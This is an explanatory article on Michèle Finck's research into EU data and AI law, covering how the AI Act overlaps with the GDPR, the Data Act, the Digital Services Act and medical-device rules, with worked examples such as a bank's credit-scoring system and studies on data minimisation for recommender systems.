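# Michèle Finck on how the EU AI Act fits with the GDPR and other EU digital law

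## Michèle Finck and the EU laws that apply to AI

Michèle Finck is Professor of Law and Artificial Intelligence at the University of Tübingen in Germany, where she studies the European Union's rules on AI and data. She became the chair's first holder in 2021. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition reported in *Michèle Finck Appointed Professor of Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that she had been a senior research fellow there since 2017, after a doctorate in European law at Oxford (2015), and had also held posts at the London School of Economics, Keble College, Oxford, and University College London. The early entries in the University of Tübingen's *Publications* are mostly about EU constitutional law, and her first book was *Subnational Authorities in EU Law* (2017). She then wrote about blockchain, in a second book in 2018 and an article on blockchains and the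 GDPR, the EU's data protection law. From 2020 she wrote with computer scientists about whether personalisation systems can respect two GDPR principles, data minimisation and purpose limitation. Her article-by-article commentary on the EU's AI Act came out in 2026. Her article for the *Common Market Law Review*, on how the Act affects the member states' own power to legislate, is close to her early work on EU constitutional law.

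Finck explained in ZEISS's *Interview with Professor Michèle Finck* why a scholar of AI needs data law. AI systems need data to produce useful outputs, and large models learn their patterns from vast and varied datasets. She said that one core goal of data protection law is to give people control over what happens to their personal information, and that this control becomes crucial once AI systems draw insights from data at scale. She also said that the EU has regulated data "more heavily than virtually any other jurisdiction on Earth", which she presented as a sign of global leadership, though critics of the EU's digital rulebook complain of much the same thing.

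### The GDPR and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to most processing of personal data, whether or not AI does the processing. Under its first article, it aims to protect people's fundamental rights and to let personal data move freely within the EU. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, reproduces the regulation's definitions in *CHAPTER I*. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and an online identifier or a location can be enough to make someone identifiable. Processing covers nearly anything done with data, from collecting it to erasing it.

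The GDPR's main duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides, alone or with others, the purposes and means of the processing. It doesn't matter who built the software. A bank that scores loan applicants with a model it bought is a controller, because it decides why and how to use the applicants' data.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, instead covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It most closely resembles the EU's product-safety laws. Austria's communications regulator, RTR, notes that lawmakers drew on product law, including the rules on medical devices, when defining the Act's various roles. According to a workshop notice from Finck's chair, published in the University of Tübingen's *News*, legal scholars have stressed this resemblance since the Commission's first proposal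 and have found comparatively less focus on fundamental rights.

The Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as safety, but it uses the methods of product-safety law. The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document its design, put it through a conformity assessment and affix the CE marking, which is also used on products such as toys.

Providers and deployers have most of the duties, and the European Commission's *Article 3* gives their official definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks), or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The bank that bought its scoring model is therefore a deployer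 as well as a controller. The company that sold the model is the provider, and it may never see the applicants' data.

How much the Act demands depends on risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels, from nine banned practices, such as social scoring, down to the many systems that pose minimal risk or none. Most of the Act's requirements concern the level just below the bans, high-risk systems. Under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can enter this class in two ways:

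- **As a product.** The AI is a safety component of a product under one of the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.
- **Through its use.** Annex III lists sensitive uses. They include sorting CVs, scoring exams, credit scoring and remote biometric identification.

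A system intended for one of the listed uses is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment before marketing the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. A concept from data protection law can therefore determine whether the AI Act's main requirements apply to a hiring tool.

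### When the AI Act's duties apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the most demanding of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came out of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The reason it gives for the delay is practical: the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* takes the amendment into account:

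- **2 February 2025:** the definitions, the duty to promote staff's AI literacy and the first eight bans.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models.
- **2 August 2026:** most of the remaining rules, including transparency duties, and the start of enforcement.
- **2 December 2026:** a ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.
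- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, originally due on 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028:** the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027.

The new duties don't apply to high-risk systems that reach the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

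In December 2026, a company that sells or uses CV-sorting software must already comply with the GDPR, but the AI Act's high-risk duties for that software are still a year away. Much of the overlap between the two laws has yet to take effect, and lawyers have to work it out from the texts because there are no court cases on how the high-risk duties operate.

### Data sharing, platforms and regulated products

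The GDPR limits what organisations may do with data. Two newer laws are meant to increase data sharing. One of them, the Data Governance Act, has applied since September 2023. The European Commission says it regulates the processes and structures for voluntary data sharing. Finck co-wrote a 2023 article on one of the Act's subjects, the intermediaries that connect data holders with data users.

The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives anyone who owns, rents or leases a connected product, such as a car or a fitness tracker, the right to obtain the data its use generates. The "data holder", typically the manufacturer, must provide it. According to the European Commission's *Data Act explained*, the right covers raw and pre-processed data but not what a company infers from it. The GDPR takes precedence over this right, so if the data is about someone other than the user,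 the holder needs a valid legal basis, such as consent, before releasing it.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and mitigate the risks of their services and to undergo audits. The European Union's July 2026 regulation connects these duties to the AI Act. When an AI system forms part of a very large platform, assessment of the AI starts with the platform's DSA risk assessment. The Commission, which already supervises such platforms under the DSA, also becomes that system's regulator under the AI Act.

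Sector law also applies to some AI systems. For example, a medical device containing high-risk AI has to satisfy both the EU's safety rules for medical devices and the AI Act. The manufacturer may build the AI Act's checks into the risk and quality management it already runs for the device. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where particular AI Act requirements can be dropped because a sector law protects people at least as well.

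The EU went further for machinery and exempted it from most of the AI Act, but it did not do the same for medical devices. The Commission will write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced this change as "no overlapping rules for machinery product safety".

### One system under several laws

These laws can apply to the same AI tool because each regulates a different aspect of it. Suppose a professional networking site that counts as a very large platform under the DSA builds an AI tool that ranks job applicants for employers. Under the AI Act, the tool is a high-risk system because Annex III lists recruitment and the tool profiles applicants by evaluating their personal data. The site is the provider and each employer is a deployer. Under the GDPR, the ranking is processing of personal data, and the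 site, the employer or both together may be controllers, depending on who decides why and how the data is processed. Under the DSA, the site has to assess the risks of its platform as a whole, including this tool.

Several EU laws can also apply to a wristband that warns heart patients of an irregular rhythm. It is a medical device, and if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, its AI is high-risk under the AI Act's product route. Its readings are health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data. It is also a connected product, so the Data Act gives a hospital that rents a stock of wristbands a right to the raw readings. Because the readings are about patients, the hospital also needs a legal basis under the GDPR to receive them. The Data Act's right of access does not cover the AI's conclusions about a patient's heart, because these are inferences.

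| Law | Who must comply | Test of risk | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controllers, and processors who act for them | The controller judges the risk to people's rights, with a formal impact assessment if it is likely to be high | National data protection authorities |
| AI Act | Mainly providers and deployers | Classes laid down in the Act, by type of product or by use | National market surveillance authorities; the Commission for general-purpose models and some systems |
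| Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines, among others | The very large ones assess the risks of their whole service | The Commission, for the very large ones |
| Data Act | Chiefly data holders | No general test, but limits to protect trade secrets and product security | Authorities that each member state designates |
| Medical devices rules | Mainly manufacturers | Assessment of the device, by an outside body for all but the lowest-risk kinds | The outside bodies before sale, national authorities afterwards |

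The two laws' tests of risk can easily give different results. An AI system's class under the AI Act depends largely on the purpose its provider intends, so the applicant-ranking tool is high-risk for every employer that uses it. The GDPR assessment depends on what a particular controller does with particular people's data, so two employers with the same tool may reach different results. Some systems fall under the stricter rules of only one of the two laws. A safety component in a lift can be high-risk without processing any personal data. A shop's model for predicting what its customers will buy is probably not high-risk, but the shop still needs a legal basis for using their data.

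Supervision is just as divided. The Commission would oversee the networking site under both the AI Act and the DSA, employers who use the ranking tool would answer to national market surveillance authorities, and everyone would answer to data protection authorities for the personal data. Two laws remain separate even when the same regulator enforces both. Under the July 2026 regulation, authorities may use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees, and they must take account of earlier fines for the same conduct.

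Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their national authorities, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the summer of 2026, found that several had still not done so.

Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two provisions, one on using sensitive data to correct bias and one on personal data in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision. The GDPR may also change, since the Digital Omnibus includes a second proposal on data law. The member states' governments agreed their position on that proposal on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They had yet to negotiate with the Parliament. Meanwhile,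 a developer who meets every requirement of the AI Act must still follow the GDPR's principles, which lawmakers did not write mainly for machine learning. Finck began studying how well those principles fit machine learning before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

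## 2020–2021: whether GDPR principles can work for machine-learning data

The GDPR applies to training data only if the data is personal. A company may keep, combine and reuse anonymous data without regard to the regulation, so the distinction between personal and anonymous data matters a great deal. In *They who must not be identified*, Finck and Pallas (2020) examined this distinction from both legal and computer science perspectives and found that the authorities applying the GDPR did not agree on the test for whether data is personal.

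### When data counts as personal

The test for whether a person is identifiable is in Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages that precede the GDPR's articles. A person is identifiable if the controller or someone else could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. Finck and Pallas read this to mean that data is anonymous once the risk of identification is negligible, even if it is not zero. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of national authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), had set a stricter standard in 2014. It wanted anonymisation to be "as permanent as erasure", and it considered a dataset stripped of identifiers still personal if the controller kept the original. Under that standard, a hospital that needs its original records to treat patients could not release an anonymous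 version for research.

Finck and Pallas favoured the risk-based test because they considered perfect anonymisation impossible. Researchers had identified users of a video streaming service by matching its supposedly anonymous data with a public film review site. Another study suggested that 15 demographic attributes would single out 99.98% of the people in one US state. Pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, offers even less protection, because anyone with the key can match the codes to the names.

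Finck and Pallas also asked to whom a person must be identifiable. On an absolute view, data is personal for everyone if anyone can link it to a person. On a relative view, it depends on whether the particular holder can make that link. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that a website visitor's changing IP address was personal data in the German government's hands. Only the internet provider could match the address to a name, but the government had legal means of obtaining the match after a cyberattack. Finck and Pallas thought the court leaned towards the relative view but had not settled the question.

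The Court went further in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had sent comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the agency could match to names. According to the law firm Freshfields's summary of the ruling, data is anonymous from a recipient's perspective if the recipient has no reasonable means of re-identifying anyone. The data remained personal for the agency, which had the key to the codes. The EDPB followed the Court in draft guidelines of July 2026. In *Context Is Not a Loophole*, digidata explains that anonymity may now vary from one organisation to another, and that each relevant organisation needs its own assessment.

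It is unclear how many companies this will help. Internet Policy Review's *A landmark ruling without a sequel* reports warnings that pseudonymised data may only rarely fall outside the GDPR. It also points to an unresolved problem with advertising, where a company can single out a person's record and target them without learning their name.

The question of anonymity also arises for trained models, because they store numerical parameters instead of records but can sometimes reproduce their training data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it, or of obtaining that data through queries, must be insignificant. This is close to the standard Finck and Pallas had defended, and it means a developer can't avoid the GDPR just by deleting the training set.

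### Why specifying a purpose is easy

In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), Asia Biega, a computer scientist, and Michèle Finck set out to rebut several writers' conclusion that these two GDPR principles could not survive big data. The article covers systems that profile people, personalise services or make decisions about individuals. Purpose limitation requires a controller to define what data is for before collecting it, and data minimisation forbids using more than that purpose needs. Machine learning often reuses data from elsewhere and tends to benefit from more of it. In 2016, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova wrote that data must be available for reuse "for different purposes over and over again", and Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins said that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned".

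Purpose specification, one of the two parts of purpose limitation, requires a purpose to be specific, explicit and legitimate. The Working Party considered "improving user experience" too vague. This is a problem for a streaming service, which could recommend films from cinema ticket sales without collecting any user data, and collects that data mostly to improve its recommendations. Yet Biega and Finck thought the service would very likely meet the requirement if it said it uses the data to "provide personalized video recommendations", even though the processing would be exactly the same. They concluded that specification is largely a matter of skilled legal drafting and doesn't really limit what controllers do, although it does make them think about their reasons in advance. Controllers may even benefit from listing purposes they have no present plan to pursue.

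Compatible use is a much stronger constraint. Regulators compare a new use with the original purpose, considering how closely the two are related, what people would reasonably expect, the nature of the data, the effects on people and the controller's safeguards. A shop that collected addresses for billing can't use them to recommend products by location. It also can't make the new use compatible by choosing a different legal ground, such as its own legitimate interests.

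Biega and Finck give the example of an online outdoor shop whose reuse of data might be compatible with the original purpose. The shop collects product ratings to improve its recommendations of hiking gear, then begins to sell hiking clothes. It finds that customers' preferences in gear, such as for a brand or price range, predict their preferences in clothes. The old ratings therefore improve the clothing recommendations, and Biega and Finck suggest that the shop could argue the two uses are compatible. In computational terms, two purposes would be compatible when their performance metrics are positively correlated.

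They warn that some correlations will be spurious. A bigger difficulty is that correlation addresses only how closely two purposes are related. If the ratings also helped an insurer predict customers' health, the metrics might correlate just as well, but few customers would expect that use, and it could affect them seriously. The proposal works for the shop because gear and clothes are also close in every other respect.

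### Research, statistics and consent

Scientific research is one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows data to be reused for a purpose that would not ordinarily count as compatible. Such reuse is subject to safeguards, and Recital 159 defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work. Biega and Finck found it hard to separate research from other work inside a technology company. Google, for example, places research scientists in engineering teams, where many of them develop products. If the exemption covered only separate research departments, companies would have a legal reason to break up mixed teams.

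The rule on statistics matters more for training. Under Recital 162, the result must be aggregate data, and nobody may use it to support decisions about a particular person. For example, forecasting how many customers will leave a company counts as statistics, but predicting that a particular customer will leave and offering them a better deal does not.

A search engine may train a general ranking model on many people's data and then use one person's history to reorder that person's results. Biega and Finck suggest that the training might count as statistical analysis because it produces an aggregate model, while applying the model to an individual would not. This distinction does not work for some recommender systems, in which the same training run produces both the general model and the individual results.

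Biega and Finck add that such training would not be subject to data minimisation, but this is doubtful because Article 89(1) of the GDPR requires safeguards for statistical processing that ensure, in particular, respect for data minimisation. The statistics rule can relax purpose limitation without permitting unlimited collection.

Biega and Finck doubted that personalised services can often obtain valid consent, which seems the simplest way round purpose limitation. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The French authority fined Google €50 million in 2019, partly because the company had spread its explanation of purposes across several pages. In British research from the same year, 63% of people accepted that advertising funds online services, but the figure fell to 36% once they learned that personalised ads draw on personal data beyond browsing history. People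 can also withdraw consent at any time, and a company that has trained a model on their data may then have to retrain it.

### Testing how much data a recommender needs

Data minimisation requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary. Biega and Finck note that a shop generally does not need a customer's full date of birth to recommend products. Adequacy can require more data, for instance about a group that the dataset under-represents. How much data is necessary is partly an empirical question, which Finck had already worked on with Biega, Peter Potash, Hal Daumé III and Fernando Diaz.

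In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020), Biega, Potash and colleagues treated the purpose of collecting data as a level of performance and proposed two definitions of minimisation. Under global minimisation, a service finds the smallest number of ratings per user, *k*, that keeps the *average* loss of quality within a limit, λ. Under per-user minimisation, *k* must keep the loss within λ for *every* user.

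They tested the idea on about 2,500 users and 170,000 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, and checked the results on Google ratings of places. They gave the recommender all the ratings of 70% of the users. For the other users, they gave it only a small selection and had it predict ratings they had held back. They used two algorithms. Nearest neighbours finds users with similar tastes, and matrix factorisation represents each user and film by a short list of numbers learned from the ratings. The table gives the typical error, in rating points on a scale from 0.5 to 5, when the researchers chose the small selection at random.

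| Maximum ratings seen per user | Average share withheld | Error, nearest neighbours | Error, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.915 | 0.818 |

Matrix factorisation lost only 0.025 points of accuracy when 90% of a user's ratings were withheld, and the quality of its top-ten ranking did not change significantly. Nearest neighbours had a lower error with seven widely rated films (0.966) than with seven random ones. The error of matrix factorisation rose as it was given more of a user's favourites, from 0.886 with one to 0.999 with fifteen, probably because favourites alone give a skewed picture of someone's taste.

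These results somewhat overstate how well minimisation works. The system had complete data about most users, so it was missing far less than 90% of the data overall. Also, 61% of the film ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4, which makes a small average error easier to achieve.

The averages concealed large losses for some individuals, and the researchers could not predict well who they would be. Six characteristics, such as the number of ratings and the popularity of the films, explained at most about 10% of the variation in losses for nearest neighbours and 40% for matrix factorisation. Biega and colleagues thought it plausible that minorities would have to provide more data to get equally good service, but they did not test this. A service could therefore easily satisfy the global definition but fail the per-user one, and the GDPR's text does not settle which definition is correct.

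Minimising the data did not make it anonymous either. Even when the researchers cut profiles to three ratings, about two well-chosen ratings were enough, on average, to distinguish one user from all the others.

### When to stop collecting

The 2020 experiment compared fixed amounts of data, but a working service has to decide when to stop while it is still collecting. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (2021), by Divya Shanmugam, Samira Shabanian, Diaz, Finck and Biega, proposed a stopping rule. It built on evidence that a model performs poorly while data is scarce, then improves steadily, and finally levels off.

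Their method, FIDO, collects a small batch of data, trains the model on samples of different sizes and fits a curve to the errors. The curve is *error = a × n⁻ᵇ*, where *n* is the amount of data and *a* and *b* have separate values for each phase. FIDO keeps collecting batches and refitting the curve until the expected improvement from one more rating falls below a threshold.

The researchers tested FIDO on film and business ratings, using datasets of 500 to 5,000 users. In one test on the larger business dataset, FIDO stopped at 41% of the data. The ideal stopping point, calculated from the full results, was 42%. A standard method that fits one curve to all the phases continued to 62% because it overestimated the benefit of more data.

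Shanmugam and colleagues argue that collection in the flat final phase would be hard to justify as "necessary". This gives "necessary" a measurable meaning, but somebody still has to decide how small an improvement counts as negligible, and the GDPR contains no number. In tests where an algorithm selected the most informative ratings to request, making that threshold five times stricter moved the ideal stopping point from 21% of the data to 96%.

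Such selective algorithms need less data overall, which seems to suit minimisation, but they took a great deal of it from a few users. The researchers recommended random collection instead. For about 20% of users, more data made the recommendations worse, so a curve that fits the whole population may be wrong for an individual.

### Four obstacles to compliance

Biega and Finck used this evidence to argue that the principles are not obsolete. Many systems could work with much less data, and less data can mean less noise. The first difficulty they identified was measurement. Engineers need definitions they can compute, whereas the GDPR sets out general principles. Engineers usually measure "user satisfaction" by something like a count of clicks, and different metrics can give conflicting results about whether a service has improved.

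Data minimisation can also conflict with fairness and accuracy, which can require more data. Article 5 of the GDPR doesn't rank its principles, so a controller has to respect all of them. For example, removing gender from a dataset may protect users but make it harder to check whether the system treats women fairly. The AI Act now has a special rule for this problem.

Removing one person's data from a trained model is also difficult. Biega and Finck noted that complete removal often meant retraining the model from scratch, which was expensive and environmentally damaging.

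They also blamed weak enforcement. Compliance is expensive, authorities lack resources, and a company may rationally accept a small risk of a fine. Even a determined inspector would struggle to prove that a company had collected too much data, because every item in a large dataset can seem to help even when a smaller and quite different set would have worked equally well.

### From film ratings to generative models

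Neither experiment shows how much personal data a large language model needs. The general finding of diminishing returns has wider support because Biega and Finck also cite work on language modelling, machine translation and image recognition. FIDO could in principle use a different curve for another kind of model. The legal argument built on these experiments is harder to apply to large language models.

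A recommender has a fairly clear purpose, and its designers can measure how well it predicts ratings. But a general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer can nearly always find some task on which more data still helps, so a test of what is "necessary for performance" may exclude very little data. Biega and Finck raised a version of this problem in 2021, warning that companies might justify collecting more data by building more complex models. Shanmugam and colleagues worried that a controller acting in bad faith would deliberately choose a model that needs a lot of data, though developers of generative AI choose such models routinely.

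Language models also differ from MovieLens in whose data they use. MovieLens users supply their own ratings and get recommendations in return, whereas much of the text used to train language models comes from the web and mentions people who may never use the product. These people have no ratings to reduce, and measuring quality per user makes little sense for someone who receives no service.

Minimisation for these models is therefore more likely to concern which sources developers use. digidata, in *Anonymisation After SRB*, lists measures that controllers should consider, including targeted collection, filtering, excluding certain sources and using synthetic data. The two experiments support the idea that developers should have to show why they need so much data, but they don't measure how these steps would affect a language model's performance.

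The argument from statistics also becomes weaker. If a model can reproduce details about people in its training data, its output is not the purely aggregate data that Recital 162 requires. A developer who relies on the statistics rule would need to show much the same thing as one who claims under Opinion 28/2024 that the model is anonymous.

### The proposed GDPR amendments

The Digital Omnibus proposal on data law would change how the GDPR treats personal data and AI training. Under its amended definition of personal data, data would not necessarily have been personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. Supporters could point to the relative approach in *EDPS v SRB*, but the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in a joint opinion. According to White, the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly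 narrow the concept of personal data". The member states rejected the change and would instead add standards for pseudonymisation.

The governments did accept the idea of a special provision for AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new Article 88 bis would let controllers rely on legitimate interests, rather than consent, to process personal data for developing or operating an AI system or model. Many developers already do this, but whether it is legal has been disputed. White reports that the governments also want safeguards under which developers could use sensitive data for training.

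Privacy campaigners see this as far more than a clarification. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" and says it creates massive loopholes. Moerel, who once wanted to abandon purpose limitation, also criticised the Commission's original AI training proposals, arguing that they "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify".

If the provision becomes law, it will settle less than its supporters and critics suggest. Legitimate interests are a legal ground for processing, and on Biega and Finck's analysis, a new legal ground doesn't make an incompatible reuse compatible or determine how much data is necessary. Unless the final text also changes the principles of purpose limitation and data minimisation, a developer who may train without consent will still have to establish whether the reuse is compatible and how much data is necessary.

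The governments still have to negotiate with Parliament, whose political groups were far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). KIberblick, citing Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027.

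## 2025–2026: where the AI Act and the GDPR overlap

Finck's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) is a 776-page commentary. The University of Tübingen says it maps the Act's "distinct legal sub-regimes" and places them within EU law as a whole. Finck reads each provision alongside other areas of EU law, including product liability, fundamental rights and data protection. The passages that matter most for the GDPR begin at paragraphs 2.33 (the Act's scope), 4.207 (data governance, including bias), 4.614 (fundamental rights impact assessments), 7.95 (personal data in sandboxes) and 10.236 (the right to an explanation). The introduction has a section on the legal status of recitals, which are not binding in the way articles are. Several of the rules on research and sensitive data rely heavily on recitals.

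The July amendment has already made parts of the book out of date. It added a ninth banned practice to the eight that Finck covers, delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems, and widened the rule on using sensitive data to correct bias.

### One bank, two sets of responsibilities

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, apart from the rules on bias correction and sandboxes, so a company that complies with the AI Act still needs a legal ground under the GDPR for using personal data.

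A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is the deployer under the AI Act and the controller of its applicants' data under the GDPR. The system is high-risk unless it only detects financial fraud. The vendor is the provider, and may also be the controller of any personal data it chose to train the model on. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers and follows the bank's instructions, it is the bank's processor under the GDPR but remains the provider under the AI Act. The bank becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the system or modifies it substantially.

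The bank therefore has most of the GDPR's duties, even though the vendor knows far more about the model. The GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their processing, but only encourages software makers to do so, in a recital. If the model relies on postcodes that closely track ethnic origin, the bank must answer to applicants for a design choice it did not make and may not know about, while the vendor must answer for it to the market surveillance authority that checks the product.

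The difficulty with controllers predates the AI Act. Finck wrote about the concept in *Cobwebs of Control: The Two Imaginations of the Data Controller in EU Law* (2021). The EU Court of Justice has interpreted it very broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), it held that a German training academy with a Facebook page was a joint controller with Facebook of the data collected from the page's visitors. The academy received only anonymous statistics, but it had helped to determine the purposes and means of the processing by choosing what those statistics should cover. A bank that chooses to score its applicants and acts on the results has much more influence than the academy did, so it could hardly avoid being a controller by saying it didn't understand the model.

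### While the model is still research

The bank might instead develop a model with a university, using records of past loans. Two research exemptions in the AI Act could apply. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing and development, including commercial work, but only until the system is placed on the market or put into service.

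The joint project would probably fail the "sole purpose" test. The university's researchers may want only publishable results, but the bank wants a working product, and they are building the same model. Kostov (2026) observes that the AI Act's research exemption excludes scientific research completely but can still seem too weak to protect scientific freedom, because the test separates such research from "product-oriented" work. The same project might well count as scientific research under the GDPR, whose recitals include privately funded work. But the GDPR would relax only some of its rules for the project, whereas Article 2(6) exempts qualifying research from the whole AI Act.

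Article 2(8) exempts the project from the Act while the model stays in the laboratory. It is doubtful whether this adds anything, because a provider's duties mostly begin when it markets a system or puts it into service, so earlier work would largely fall outside the Act anyway. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and this limit may matter more than the exemption itself. If the bank tries the model on actual loan applicants, it has to follow the Act's rules for such tests or work within a regulatory sandbox.

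Finck addressed these exemptions in *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*, a 2025 editorial in *GRUR International*. According to the University of Tübingen's summary, she argues that the exemptions are ambiguous and hard to apply, and that researchers can't be sure when their work falls outside the Act. The law may therefore not give them the safe space legislators intended. She called for clearer guidance.

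Wernick and Meding (2025), two researchers at the Tübingen institute that Finck directs, warn in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that publishing research is particularly risky. The research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, which a developer can do even free of charge. Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to release their code and models, often on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Adding a user interface or an online demo can turn a model into an AI system. A university that posted a credit-scoring model with a demo might then be the provider of a high-risk system and have to manage its risks for as long as it existed. The Act's open-source exemption would not help, because it does not cover high-risk systems.

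One reply is that a system reaches the market only "in the course of a commercial activity", and universities that share their research aren't trading. The Commission's guide to EU product rules partly supports this. Under the guide, whether a supply is commercial depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies the product and with what intentions, and occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't count. Wernick and Meding prefer a broad reading of "commercial", partly because many high-risk systems belong to public bodies, which a narrow reading would exempt. But even on a narrow reading, a public authority that develops a system for its own use is a provider, because it puts the system into service.

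The problem is harder when a university works with a company. Wernick and Meding, citing Finck's 2026 work, say that commercial activity is difficult to assess in collaborations between different kinds of partners. They accept that regulators are unlikely to pursue research organisations first, but worry that university lawyers will still discourage publication because the Act allows fines of up to €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules. They suggest ways to lower the risk, such as publishing only the model's weights or stating that the release is intended for scientific research, but concede that neither offers much certainty. They say the Commission recognised the need for guidelines on both exemptions in its Digital Omnibus proposal, though mainly because of medical AI.

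The AI Act can also apply to systems that a company keeps in-house. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", so a bank that builds a scoring model and uses it only on its own customers is both a provider and a deployer. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question whether, and how far, the Act applies when an AI company uses an unreleased model internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and developers increasingly use such models to help build their successors. This use is research in the ordinary sense, but science is hardly its sole purpose. California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

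### Testing for bias

Before using its model, the bank may want to check whether the model wrongly refuses more applicants of one ethnic origin than another. The most direct way is to compare the results by ethnic origin, but this is a special category of data, which the GDPR forbids processing unless an exception applies. Removing it wouldn't make the model fair, since other data such as postcodes can reveal much of the same information.

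Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider first had to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias had been corrected and record why it had been necessary. IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a comparison from the privacy professionals' association, notes that Recital 70 links this permission to the GDPR's exception for "substantial public interest". Gender and age are not special categories, so a bank can test for discrimination on those grounds under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

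The original rule covered vendors, who could test a system before sale but often had no access to the people on whom their customers would use it. Banks have those people's data, but the rule didn't cover them because they are deployers. The Commission proposed moving the rule to a new Article 4a and extending it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the wider aim of making the Act easier to implement, but Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they had substantive concerns about particular measures. As Roccia explains in *A view from Brussels*, the amendment that Parliament approved in June 2026 covers both high-risk and other systems but keeps the condition that the processing be "strictly necessary".

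This makes the conflict between fairness and data minimisation easier to manage, but only for this purpose. A bank may not keep applicants' ethnic origin in case it proves useful, and it may not use a bias test to improve its marketing. At the conference Roccia covered, Stephan Geering, the privacy officer of the education company Blackboard, said the balance between the two laws "isn't quite right yet".

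### Reusing data in a sandbox

Article 59 makes the other exception, for personal data that an organisation lawfully collected for another purpose. Developers may reuse it in a regulatory sandbox to build certain AI systems in the public interest, in areas such as health, the environment, transport safety and public services. They must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the data in a separate, protected environment, and delete it afterwards. The work may not lead to decisions about the people whose data they use.

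An ordinary credit-scoring model would not qualify, because commercial lending is not one of those areas. The bank could still join a sandbox to get a regulator's advice, but its old loan records would remain subject to purpose limitation. The IAPP warns that even eligible projects still need a legal basis under the GDPR, and that member states may disagree about when "substantial public interest" provides one.

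### Two impact assessments

The bank has to examine the system's risks under both laws before using it. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when an automated evaluation of people leads to decisions that significantly affect them, as credit scoring does. In the assessment, the bank must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people's rights and the measures it will take against those risks.

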